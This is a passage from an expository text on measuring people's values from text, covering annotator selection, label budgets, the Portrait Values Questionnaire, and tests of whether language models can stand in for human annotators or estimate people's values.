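| Representation diversity | The person whose earlier texts and labels least resemble those of the other available annotators |

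For example, if very few labels so far mark a chatbot's reply as unsafe, the label-minority rule selects the available person who has called replies unsafe most often. The last three rules are meant to collect minority views early.

The researchers simulated the method on three already annotated datasets: the larger part of DICES, Hoover and colleagues' moral tweets, and a set of hate speech. They compared the results with those from training on all the labels, using scores that included the average F1 for the tenth of annotators with the lowest F1.

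| Dataset | Texts | Labels per text | Worst-served F1 with all labels | Best worst-served F1 with selected annotators | Training labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 990 | 72.8 | 12.3 | 18.4 | 38.2% |
| Moral tweets (care) | 8,434 | 3.7 | 37.7 | 42.3 | 2.5% |
| Hate speech (dehumanising language) | 17,282 | 3.4 | 0 | 0 | 3.0% to 62.5% |

Semantic diversity gave the best result on DICES, a worst-served F1 of 18.4, but most of the improvement did not depend on that rule. Choosing annotators at random raised the score to 16.7 and saved 36.8% of the labels. The remaining 1.7 points may be chance. Each round covered all 792 training conversations, so selecting texts at random or by uncertainty produced the same set. Yet semantic diversity scored 16.4 with one method and 18.4 with the other. Something incidental, such as the order of the conversations, must have caused this 2-point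 difference, which is larger than the rule's advantage over choosing annotators at random.

The better-supported finding is that collecting labels one at a time from a large pool and stopping early helped. When the researchers collected all the labels for each selected conversation, the worst-served F1 was at most 13.3, and they saved almost no labels. But even with the 38% saving, each conversation still had about 45 labels, far more than in most value datasets.

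The moral tweets had only about four labels each, so the rules for selecting annotators mostly changed the order in which the program used the same people's labels. Annotator selection saved at most 5.6% of the labels for care, while ordinary active learning saved 12.7% by leaving out whole tweets. Van der Meer and colleagues conclude that their method needs a large and diverse pool of annotators. In a live project, those people would also have to be available whenever the program selected them.

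The selection rules can also distort soft labels. A rule that favors dissenters makes disagreement seem more common than it is. In one analysis of DICES, researchers sorted conversations into low, medium and high disagreement. Towards the end of training, labels from randomly chosen annotators put 64% of conversations in the correct category, compared with 17% for labels from annotators chosen by representation diversity. Such rules may be useful for training a model, but the labels used to test it should come from randomly chosen members of the population.

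### More texts or more people

Suppose 40% of a population would see security in a resident's answer. If $K$ randomly chosen people label it, the standard error of the share who see security, roughly its typical distance from the true 40%, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times0.6}{K}}$$

If 40% of a population sees the value security in an item, the standard error of the estimated share is 0.28 with three randomly chosen annotators, 0.15 with ten and 0.07 with 50. A majority of three annotators would see security 35% of the time, although most of the population does not. With 50 annotators, this would happen 6% of the time.

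The calculation is different for an average over many texts, because the random errors on individual texts partly cancel out. For $N$ texts with $K$ labels each, from a pool of $P$ people who label equally many texts, the standard error of the average is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_P^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{NK}}$$

Here $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance between texts, $\sigma_P^2$ is the variance in how readily people see the value, and $\sigma_E^2$ is the remaining variance. Suppose that, on average, 40% of people see security in a text, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between texts and 10 points between people. The three variances are then 0.0625, 0.01 and 0.1675, which add up to 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

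| Texts | Labels per text | People in the pool | Total labels | Standard error for one text | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 100 | 3,000 | 0.28 | 0.015 |
| 300 | 10 | 100 | 3,000 | 0.15 | 0.019 |
| 60 | 50 | 100 | 3,000 | 0.07 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 4 | 3,000 | 0.28 | 0.051 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 4 | 30,000 | 0.28 | 0.050 |

With 100 people and 3,000 labels, spreading the labels over more texts makes the average more precise, while collecting more labels per text shows more clearly how opinions divide on each one. With only four people, labelling ten times as many texts barely improves the average, because their habits affect every text. Kaptein's annotators, for example, differed in how sure they had to be before marking a value. Labelling more motivations would not have shown which threshold is more common among other people.

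When researchers compare two models, some of this error cancels out because both are scored against the same four people's labels. It does not cancel if one model's labeling pattern happens to match the annotators'. For example, a model that readily marks values as present will score better with annotators who do the same.

### What simulations say about the trade-off

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated the choice between labeling more texts and having more people label each one. A panel of people labels each text, and two models each give as many answers per text as there are people. Model A's answers follow the same distribution as the people's, while model B's include some noise. The researchers looked for the smallest number of labels needed for A's advantage to be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. The table gives their results for a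 noise level of 30%.

| Dataset | Accuracy against the majority: total labels | Labels per text | Manhattan distance: total labels | Labels per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3CODE | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

The best number of people per text depended mostly on the score used. Accuracy was most reliable with many texts and one or two people per text, while Manhattan distance, which compares whole distributions, needed many people per text but fewer labels overall. Korn and Welty (2026), two of the researchers, conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual three to five people per text are often too few, and that about 1,000 labels can be enough if researchers divide them well between texts and people.

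That advice needs some caution when estimating values. On DICES, 500 labels with 80 people per conversation cover only about six conversations. That is enough in the simulation because model B is worse in the same way on every text. A real model might handle plain statements well and fail on irony, and six texts would probably not reveal this or include a rare value such as humility.

The best number of people also depends on how researchers express uncertainty. For Manhattan distance on the same three datasets, the significance test worked best with 80 to 140 people per text, but the confidence interval (the range of plausible values for the difference between the models) was narrowest with five to seven. Someone who wants to know how much better a model is may therefore need a different number of people per text from someone who only wants to know which model is better. The researchers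 did not check their results by collecting new labels.

The number of labels needed varies widely between datasets. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even existing datasets with several labels per text have too few. In the 2024 version, which used a noise level of 20%, the smallest sufficient total for one score ranged from 200 labels on a hate-speech dataset to 10,000 on tweets about Brexit. A small pilot is therefore a better guide than a general rule about the number of annotators.

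These simulations treated every label as if it came from a different person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by resampling real annotators together with their labels on all the selected texts. On DICES, with 20% noise, the number of labels needed to detect a difference in F1 rose from 5,000 to 50,000, and even 50,000 labels were no longer enough to detect a difference in accuracy. For the toxic comments, where the same small group had labelled 20 comments at a time, the number needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 1,000 to 5,000.

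Researchers can apply the same idea to their own test by drawing texts at random with replacement, drawing annotators the same way, and recalculating the difference between two models. Repeating this about 1,000 times shows how much the difference depends on the particular texts and people. The dataset has to record who gave each label, and the annotators should have many texts in common.

Resampling a pool of four annotators can show whether the result changes when one is left out or counted twice, but not what a fifth person would have said. If all four are students with similar views, the result may look stable and still be wrong for the population, and detecting that error requires annotations from new people.

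### Diverse outsiders are still outsiders

A larger and more diverse panel represents readers better, but its annotations still don't establish what the author of a text values. Suppose 10% of readers would see universalism in the citizen's sentence about the winter bill. The standard error of the estimated share would be about 0.09 with ten readers and 0.01 with 1,000. The larger panel would give a more precise estimate of how few readers see universalism, but the citizen would still say that it was her main reason.

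Diversity can help a little if it includes someone who understands the author, such as a Frisian speaker who knows what *mienskip* means. But this is a reason to match annotators to the author, and a representative panel may contain very few people like her.

Whether to pay for a diverse panel therefore depends on what the labels describe.

| Target of the label | Whom to recruit | How to spend the budget |
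|---|---|---|
| The spread of perceptions in a group | A random sample of the group, with quotas for traits that change the labels | Ten to 50 people per text, with enough texts to cover the main topics and values |
| One reader's perception | The readers whose perceptions the program has to predict | Many texts per reader |
| A fixed coding standard | Trained coders, with a diverse group consulted on the standard itself | Many texts, with two or three coders on each |
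| The author's own values | The authors | Answers from more authors, not more outsiders |

Kaptein estimates that one annotator would need 65 hours to label the whole energy survey, so four would need 260 hours in total. With the same total hours, 40 randomly chosen residents could each spend six and a half hours labeling the same tenth of the motivations. The residents' labels would give a much better picture of how people in the municipality understand those motivations, but the participants who wrote the motivations might still say they had meant something else.

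## Asking the people whose values are estimated

Liscio and colleagues recommend asking people what they meant by a text, which is the most direct way to find out. Researchers can give participants a questionnaire about their values, have them correct the labels on their own text, or show them the finished profile and ask whether it is right.

| Way of asking | What the answer describes | Main weakness |
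|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The person's priorities in general, or in a context the researchers name | People may flatter themselves or not know their priorities |
| Correcting labels | What the person meant in a particular text | A label on the screen can influence the answer |
| Judging the profile | Whether the person recognises herself | People accept profiles that would suit almost anyone |

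The answers can differ without contradicting each other. The citizen who wrote about the winter bill might put nature first in a questionnaire but keep cost-effectiveness as a label on her sentence. She might also accept a profile with security at the top because she cares about security too. Researchers who want to test a ranking of her values therefore have to ask her to rank them.

### How the Portrait Values Questionnaire works

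The current version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) has 57 items, three for each of Schwartz's 19 values. Each item describes a person in one sentence, such as "It is important to her never to annoy anyone", which measures conformity (*Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, 2024). Respondents rate how much the person resembles them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

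Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, explains that he uses portraits because people only have to recognise someone like themselves. An older questionnaire asks them to rate abstract terms such as "equality" and "wealth", which assumes that they have already put their values into words. Most people finish the 57 portraits in four to eight minutes.

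To score the answers, researchers average the three items for each value, then subtract the person's average over all 57 items. Suppose two residents, Anna and Bram, answer the three items about protecting nature.

| | Anna | Bram |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on nature | 5, 6, 4 | 4, 5, 3 |
| Average for nature | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Average of all 57 answers | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Final score for nature | −0.2 | +0.7 |

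Anna rated nature higher than Bram did, but she gave high ratings to nearly everything, and her ratings for nature are slightly below her average. Bram gave lower ratings overall, and his ratings for nature are well above his average. Schwartz prefers scores relative to each person's average because people's choices depend on trade-offs between values. But subtracting the average also removes a real difference if Anna does care more than Bram about most things.

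Subtracting the same number from all of Anna's scores doesn't change their order, so it doesn't affect a test that compares her ranking with an estimated one, for example by Kemeny distance. It does affect comparisons between people, such as checking whether a program gives higher nature scores to those who care more about nature. The scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), specifies which analyses need the subtraction.

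The scores are imprecise. If Anna changes one answer by one point, the average for that value moves by a third of a point, which could easily change its rank among the 19. It is safer to treat values that close together as tied. Schwartz reports an average reliability of 0.72 for the 19 values, measured by how consistently people answer the three items for each value. By the classical test theory used earlier for annotators, even a perfect estimate of a value would correlate with the questionnaire at only about √0.72, or 0.85. The 21-item version, which covers ten values and takes two to five minutes, has an average reliability of 0.57, which limits the correlation to about 0.75.

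Researchers also can't use the PVQ to directly check the rankings from the Dutch energy survey, because it has no items on leadership in the energy transition or cost-effectiveness. They would have to write and test new portraits, or ask residents to make the pairwise comparisons of the five values that the two evaluators made on their behalf. Schwartz notes that researchers can also change the PVQ's instructions to ask about a specific context, such as work. Asking residents to answer with energy policy in mind would bring the questionnaire closer to what the survey measured.

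### Letting people correct the labels on their own text

People who wrote a text can catch mistakes that outsiders would miss. In *Value Faces*, a language model rated people's values from their private chats, and the participants then read its explanations. One exchange seemed to contain threats and religious language, but the participant explained that it was an inside joke about the film *The Exorcist*. The model took another participant's hard work on a group project as concern for the group's welfare, but he said that he "just wanted to get things done". The researchers decided against outside annotators, partly because they would have lacked this background and partly because they would have had to read private messages.

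Researchers can have authors choose values from the full list before showing them the program's labels. They learn more this way than by just asking whether a label is correct, because agreeing is easy. It also reveals values that the program missed.

If there is time for only one question, researchers can plant some labels that have no visible connection to the text. Suppose residents accept 85% of the program's labels but also 30% of the planted ones. If they accept every correct label, the share of the program's labels that are correct is

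$$\frac{0.85-0.30}{1-0.30}\approx 0.79$$

The true share is probably lower, because people will accept the program's mistakes more often than the planted labels, which are less plausible. Participants should know beforehand that some labels are deliberately wrong.

Corrected labels can also be used to adjust annotators' estimates for a whole group, but they cover only what people wrote. If a resident never mentioned nature, there is no nature label for her to correct, so a ranking of her values needs a separate check.

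### Comparing a chatbot's reading with people's own

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat for about a month with "Day", a chatbot running on Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from 2025. The researchers instructed Day to behave like a curious friend and did not mention values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages about work, hobbies, families and worries. They also completed the 57-item PVQ. A language model then answered the same items for each participant, using only the chats.

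The model matched the participant's answer exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. The rank correlation between the two sets of value scores was about 0.58.

| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Face (protecting one's public image) | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 |
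| Self-direction of thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

The percentages make the model look more accurate than the kappas do. On self-direction of thought, the model was usually within a point of the participant, but its kappa was almost zero. Probably nearly everyone described themselves as an independent thinker, so the model could come close by rating everyone highly, without telling people apart. The same could be true of the overall 63.6%. Schwartz found that people use the upper end of the scale more, and a program that always answered 5 would be within one point of every 4, 5 and 6. The correlation of 0.58 may have a similar weakness if it pools different values, because most people rank benevolence above power. A good baseline for both figures would be the average participant's profile, or another participant's.

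The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. Yun and colleagues suspect that this tendency came from its training data. Another possible reason is that traditions seldom come up in casual chat and the model treated silence as indifference. It did this with one participant who had rated an item on the security of society 5. The subject had never come up in his chats, but the model gave the item a 2, with the explanation that he didn't really think about it.

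If a model rates tradition 0.8 points too low on average, adding 0.8 to everyone's score would correct a municipality's average, but not the ranking of its residents from more to less traditional.

Other mistakes came from reading too much into details. The model rated one participant low on wealth partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. It gave another participant the highest score for wanting to avoid shame, with a stated confidence of 95%, because she had written about being embarrassed. She rated herself 3 and explained that she didn't much care what others thought of her.

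### Why being convinced is no measure of accuracy

By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values. This is a belief about AI in general, and some of them may have held it before the study began. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one from their own questionnaire and one from the model, 15 of the 20 found the questionnaire chart more accurate. At least eight people therefore believed that AI can understand human values even though they found the model's chart of their own values less accurate.

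The model's explanations also influenced people. The participant who gave a 5 for the security of society read the model's reasoning for its rating of 2 and decided that the model was right. He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up a value he holds because the explanation was fluent. Yun and colleagues treat the case as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and they distinguish perceived from actual alignment throughout.

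If researchers measure agreement only after people have read a model's explanations, they can mistake persuasion for accuracy. Suppose a model's estimates match 30 of a person's 57 answers. After reading its explanations, she changes ten of her other answers to match the estimates. The model now matches 40 answers, although its estimates have not changed.

Some changes of mind correct errors in the original answers. One participant found that she had misread some questions, and another said that Koreans like her tend to choose the middle of a scale. Both preferred the model's chart to their own. Researchers should still test the model against the original answers, and record later changes separately with the reasons for them. Having misread a question is a better reason for a change than thinking the explanation sounded right.

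### Recording answers before showing any results

*Value Faces* avoided this problem by questioning participants before showing them their value profiles. The 18 participants each uploaded three to seven chat logs, 79 in total, from conversations with friends, relatives, colleagues and groups. The system gave each person a separate value profile for each relationship. Each participant judged up to ten statements of the form "I show more achievement toward my adviser than toward my friends" on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, for a total of 174 answers.

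The researchers compared these answers with the standardised difference between the two relationships, the gap between their average ratings divided by the standard deviation. For each unit increase in this difference, the odds of a higher level of agreement rose by a factor of 1.78 (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.23). A person with an even chance of agreeing when the difference was zero would agree 64% of the time at one unit and 76% at two. Among non-neutral answers, 71.2% matched the direction of the system's estimate. Guessing would give about 50%, since the researchers randomised which relationship came first.

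The order of the questions mattered for at least one participant. Some of his profiles were the opposite of his own answers, but after reading the conversations behind them, he said he couldn't dispute the system's logic. If the researchers had asked him afterwards, they might have counted these failures as successes.

The 71.2% still doesn't show the system's overall accuracy, because the researchers asked only about the largest differences it had found for each person. They argue that people can't reliably judge very small ones. But if a participant felt she was far more traditional with her grandmother than with her friends, and the system found no difference, the questionnaire would not have asked her about it. Asking participants to name a few differences before they see the prepared questions would reveal such omissions.

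Some of the agreement may also come from common knowledge about relationships. Anyone might guess, without reading the messages, that a student shows more concern for achievement with an adviser than with a friend. A program given only the type of relationship would be a useful baseline.

### Why one relationship need not match a general profile

*Value Faces* also gave its participants the PVQ, but did not treat a mismatch with it as a mistake. The PVQ measures what matters to a person in general, whereas a chat shows what they express to someone in particular. One participant's messages showed more power and less benevolence in a group project he led than in one where he was an ordinary member. Both profiles can be right even if neither matches his PVQ.

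A value can also matter to someone but hardly appear in their messages. One participant said he valued achievement far more than his chats suggested. Another texted his friends but phoned his father about anything important, so his messages left out much of that relationship. Schwartz likewise accepts that people's priorities in a particular situation may vary around their general ones.

The same applies to the energy survey, where a resident's explanations show only which values she applied to the six policy options. A fair test therefore compares the estimate with her own ranking of the values that mattered to those choices, not with her answers to a general questionnaire.

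### Earlier comparisons of text and questionnaires

In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) had 767 people write for at least six minutes about their most important values, and for another six about what they had done in the past week. They also completed the Schwartz Value Survey, the older questionnaire with abstract terms. A program looked for words that often occurred together and found 16 themes in the essays about values, such as religion, family and honesty, and 27 themes in the essays about the week.

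The themes from the value essays matched the questionnaire scores only weakly, even where the connection was intuitive, as between religious words and tradition. The questionnaire scores were related to 6 of the 27 everyday themes, and the essay themes to 14. Boyd and colleagues concluded that questionnaires are inadequate for describing people's values and that free writing predicts behaviour better.

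The first result is a useful warning, but the design of the second comparison favours text. The researchers measured both values and behaviour by counting words in essays by the same person. Someone who likes to write about family will use family words in both essays, whatever she values or does. The researchers repeated the study with Facebook posts and removed the words that both sets of themes shared. Text still did much better, but both measures again came from the same people's posts. Purchases or votes would be a more independent measure of behaviour.

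The weak match also leaves open whether programs can estimate Schwartz's values from text, because themes such as work and family are not values in his theory, and one theme can express several values. Yun and colleagues made a closer comparison by having a language model answer the same 57 items as the participants.

*Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* (van der Meer et al., 2023) built value profiles for thousands of Reddit users by counting how often their posts mentioned each value. It then tested whether users who disagreed with each other had less similar profiles than users who agreed. Six of the 100 versions of the test found evidence that disagreeing users had less similar profiles, but most favoured the conclusion that they did not.

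The researchers then recruited 26 other people, who completed the 21-item PVQ and said whether they agreed with 22 posts. When these self-reported profiles replaced one of the two estimated profiles in each pair, most results became undecided. The estimated profiles may have hidden a real connection, or the change may only reflect the smaller amount of data, which was 572 judgements.

The 26 people had not written the posts, so this did not test whether the estimates were right. The program learned to detect whether a value was relevant to a text but not whether the text supported or opposed it, so a user who constantly attacked tradition could get a high score for it. Giving the PVQ to the Reddit users could have revealed such errors. Van der Meer and colleagues call for datasets that contain both posts and self-reports from the same people.

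### Objections to self-report, and what to do about them

People may describe themselves as more generous or less materialistic than they are. *Value Portrait* (2025) argues that the PVQ reduces this tendency by asking how similar people are to a description rather than whether they agree with a statement. Subtracting a person's average answer from their scores hardly corrects for it. If Anna overstates each of her three answers about caring for others by one point, her score for caring is still 0.95 too high after the subtraction, and her score for every other value is 0.05 too low. Making people choose between equally respectable values, such as protecting the landscape and letting residents decide for themselves, works better. Residents may also answer more frankly if the municipality never sees individual replies.

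A second objection is that people have limited knowledge of their own values. Portraits help because people don't need to have thought about their values beforehand, but answers can still depend on mood or a misread sentence. Researchers can ask the same questions again a few weeks later. Suppose residents compare pairs of values twice and give the same answer 80% of the time. If each answer has the same independent chance $p$ of reflecting a resident's settled view, then

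$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.8$$

and $p$ is about 0.89. Even a program that knew every resident's settled view would match only 89% of their answers on one occasion, so a score of 75% would be better than it looks. Consistent answers can still be wrong, since someone may hold the same flattering view of herself for years.

People also fail to act on values they sincerely hold. One participant in Yun and colleagues' study rated care for nature 5, while the model rated it 2. She saw some truth in the model's rating because she cared about nature but wasn't doing much for it. Researchers can examine this gap by testing whether people's own ratings or the model's better predict later choices that neither was based on. Six months after the energy survey, for example, they could ask residents to choose between a cheaper wind farm near a village and a more expensive one out of sight. If the estimated ranking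 predicts 70% of such choices and the residents' own ranking predicts 60%, the estimate is the better guide to what they will choose.

It doesn't follow that the estimate is the better account of what they value. A tenant who can't install solar panels, or a family that can't afford them, may care about the climate as much as a homeowner who has them. The later choices should therefore be open to everyone and cost everyone about the same. Predictions based only on earlier choices would be a suitable baseline, since people may repeat those choices.

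The Barnum effect, people's tendency to accept vague profiles as accurate, is a particular problem when they judge a finished profile. "You value your independence but care about the people close to you" would suit almost anyone. Yun and colleagues saw something similar when participants rated answers that an AI had written in their name, on a scale from 0% ("not like me at all") to 100% ("very much like me"). Answers based on their chats averaged 77%, answers based on their PVQ scores 73%, and answers based on random values 51%. Some participants gave the random answers middling ratings because those answers were general enough to fit any values. This makes 51% a better baseline than zero for judging the 77%. Some of the difference may also come from style, since the AI could imitate how participants wrote.

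The remedy is to show people their own profile alongside someone else's and ask which one is theirs. Yun and colleagues included charts showing the opposite of each participant's values, but an opposite is easy to reject. The profile of a real person of similar age and background is a harder test. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) collected PVQ profiles from a representative sample of 959 Americans instead of inventing them, because real profiles contain combinations of priorities that people have. A Dutch test could use other residents' profiles in the same way.

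If 100 residents each chose between their own estimated profile and a neighbour's, about 50 would choose correctly by chance, and more than 60 correct choices would be hard to explain by luck. A stricter test replaces the neighbour's profile with the average profile of the whole municipality. If residents can't tell their own profile from the average, the program may not have found anything specific to them. In both tests, residents should choose before reading any explanation, and the two profiles should have the same format and level of detail.

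Finally, the people who reply may differ from those who don't, and they may not share everything relevant. Many of the energy survey's participants who gave only points would probably ignore a follow-up too. Participants in *Value Faces* had a median age of 19.5, and several people in its pilot sessions held back conversations they considered too sensitive.

Researchers can reduce this bias by inviting a random sample, keeping the task short, paying participants and sending reminders. They can also use what they already know about people who don't reply. Suppose they invite 200 residents, half of whom wrote long explanations in the original survey and half short ones.

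| | Invited | Replied | Confirmed the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long explanations | 100 | 60 | 48 (80%) |
| Short explanations | 100 | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Total | 200 | 80 | 60 (75%) |

The 75% gives too much weight to people who wrote a lot, whose values are easier to estimate. Since the two groups are equally large among those invited, a fairer figure is the average of 80% and 60%, or 70%. This assumes that people who replied resemble the others in their group. Otherwise, the true figure could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the 120 people who did not reply would have confirmed the estimate, to 90%, if all of them would have. Twenty more replies from these people would narrow the range by ten percentage points, but inviting more people who reply at the same rate would not narrow it.

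## Using language models in place of annotators or participants

Recruiting people takes time and many never reply, so researchers increasingly use language models instead. A model can supply the reference labels that other programs have to match. It can answer as a member of a group, such as farmers or people over 50. It can also play a participant whose values the researchers set in advance, so they know the correct estimate.

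### Reference labels from two models

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* tests how well language models recognise Schwartz's ten values in 1,000 Russian texts. The correct answers came from two other models. ValueLlama, a model specialised in values, labelled a large pool of texts, and GPT-4.1-mini relabelled 43,165 of them. The researchers kept the one-third of these texts on which both models chose the same value, then took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value. Two people then labelled each of the selected texts again.

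At least one of the two people chose the models' label for 95.0% of the texts, and both did for 61.1%. Counted one judgement at a time, people matched the models 78.1% of the time. If the two people's matches are independent, this single number produces both of the others:

$$0.781^2=0.610\qquad\qquad 1-(1-0.781)^2=0.952$$

The 95% figure is high because a label counted as supported if it matched either of two annotators. Adding a third annotator with the same match rate would raise the figure to 99% without improving any label. Even labels that matched only half of all judgements would reach 75% with two annotators and 97% with five. The match rate per judgement, 78.1%, is therefore a better measure of the labels' quality.

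The same data also contain better evidence for the labels. The two people agreed with each other on 624 texts and chose the models' value for all but 13 of these. The models' label matched a person more often than the two people matched each other (62.4%). For these texts, the models' label seems to approximate the most common reading well.

But the researchers had discarded the texts on which the two models disagreed, and those were probably harder to label. The models agreed on 58% of the texts that ValueLlama had labelled as power and only 19% of those it had labelled as stimulation. GPT-4.1-mini could also answer that a text expressed none of the values, while the human annotators had to choose one. A municipality that wants labels for every resident's answer can't leave out the hard ones, so it should expect a lower match rate.

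### Tests for replacing an annotator

Human annotators don't match each other perfectly either, so a match rate alone can't show whether a model is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares the model with each human annotator in turn. The test needs at least three annotators and about 50 to 100 texts.

1. Leave out one annotator. For each text, count how many of the remaining annotators agree with that person and how many agree with the model.
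2. Calculate the share of texts on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Reduce the person's share by an allowance for the lower cost of model labels: 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's reduced share.
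5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose the model and an expert tie on 60 of 100 texts, the expert does better on 22 and the model on 18. The model then does at least as well as the expert on 78% of the texts, and the expert does at least as well as the model on 82%. A 20-point allowance means the model only has to beat 62%, so it wins even though the expert did slightly better. Anyone who reports a pass should therefore also report the allowance.

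At least one of the six models, mostly from 2024, that Calderon and colleagues tried passed their test on nine of ten datasets. However, they prove that a model that always gives the majority label gets a perfect score on categorical labels. The test therefore suits labels that follow a fixed standard, but a model could pass it while leaving out every minority reading. For subjective tasks, Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to annotators from minorities or to texts that a single annotator flags.

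A model can also score well on a rare value without detecting it. If few texts express humility, a model that never marked it would tie with the annotators on nearly every text. Something similar happened with ratings of whether summaries were consistent with their source. People gave the top mark 89% of the time, and the model with the best result gave it about as often, although its ratings across the whole dataset barely correlated with people's. Weighting each text by the inverse of its majority label's frequency fixes this, because the few texts with humility then count as much in total as the many without it.

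The test also needs many labels from each person. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators rated ten pairs of texts each, which was far too few to show whether the model beat any of them. The social-media study by Epstein and colleagues, with 30 posts per person, would have a similar problem. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by ignoring who gave which label. Researchers draw three human labels for each text, replace one with the model's, and calculate Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. They repeat this with many random samples of texts and labels. The model passes if they can be confident that it raises disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.42, disagreement is 0.58, so alpha must fall by less than 0.058 and stay above about 0.36.

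Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 71 of 201 combinations passed the test, or 95 when each model used its best prompt. On a set of images with known correct labels, the test passed eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as people and none of the 36 that were less accurate. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a correct answer.

Passing the test means little when human annotators hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only for agreement of at least 0.2. The five students who labelled values in the Dutch motivations had a kappa of 0.014, so their labels could not have justified replacing annotators with a model. Pooling all annotators' labels can also hide a model's failure within a particular group. In the smaller part of DICES, four models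 passed on the pooled labels, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

### Comparing models with moral annotators

In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) ranked three language models among the people who had labelled moral foundations in tweets, Reddit comments and news. They treated each model as one more annotator and used a Bayesian method to estimate the correct labels and every annotator's reliability together. MACE, the program used to merge the ValueEval'23 labels, also estimates both together.

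The models typically ranked in the top quarter. On average, they missed a foundation in 19.4% of the texts that expressed it, compared with 52.7% for people. They wrongly marked a foundation in 16.1% of the other texts, compared with 10.1% for people. This small difference in false marks matters for rare values. If 50 of 1,000 texts express a value, a model with these error rates would mark about 193 texts and a person about 120. Counting the marks would overestimate the value's frequency almost fourfold with the model and more than twofold with the person.

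Like MACE, the method assumes one correct label per text, so if an annotator applies a stricter standard for loyalty, for example, it counts the texts they don't label as loyalty as missed cases. Skorski and Landowska had an expert review selected texts in which the models had found much more moral content than people had, and the expert mostly agreed with the models. This suggests that people overlook some moral content, but the selection contained only this kind of disagreement, so it could not show how often the models find moral content that isn't there.

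### The case for model labels

The strongest argument for model labels is scale. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* compared several methods of adapting a chatbot's advice to a person's values and scored 20,064 responses for each method. At a minute per response, a person would need about 334 hours to score just one method. Model labels can also be accurate enough for many purposes. In Epstein and colleagues' data, a fine-tuned GPT-4o predicted readers' ratings better than another reader's ratings did.

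Consistency is another advantage, since a model with a fixed prompt doesn't get tired and avoids the problem Kaptein had with annotators who needed different degrees of certainty. But in *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), the models that were worst at recognising moralising language gave the most consistent answers across prompts. Models can also be biased towards one label. Those tested on the Russian texts chose benevolence for 29.5% of the texts labelled universalism, but universalism for only 2.9% of the texts labelled benevolence. Labelling more texts would not average out this bias.

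Researchers can keep most of the benefit of scale by correcting the model's labels with a random sample of human labels, much as they can correct vicarious labels. Wang and Li (2026) tested this in *Beyond Hard Labels* by estimating how labels differ between sources, such as whether hate speech is more common on Twitter than on Reddit. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, when they used probabilities from the open model Qwen3-32B.

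| Texts | Human sample alone | Model alone | Model corrected with the human sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion in news sentences | 12.35 | 16.80 | 11.30 |
| Hate speech | 5.23 | 3.84 | 4.78 |
| Types of protest event | 5.19 | 4.06 | 4.30 |

The uncorrected model gave the best estimates on two datasets and the worst on the third. Without human labels, researchers could not have known whether its estimates were good or bad for their dataset. The corrected estimates always had less error than the human sample alone, but only by 9% to 17%. Since sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, collecting roughly 20% to 45% more human labels would give the same improvement.

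### Answering as a member of a group

Researchers can estimate how a group would read a text by telling a model to answer as a member of that group, such as a woman over 50. This technique is called persona prompting. Weerasooriya and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 could not predict what supporters of different parties would find offensive. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found that persona prompting's results varied more than those of any other prompting method tested and were often the worst. Persona prompting failed for groups such as people over 50, and in several cases none of the confidence intervals contained the true figure.

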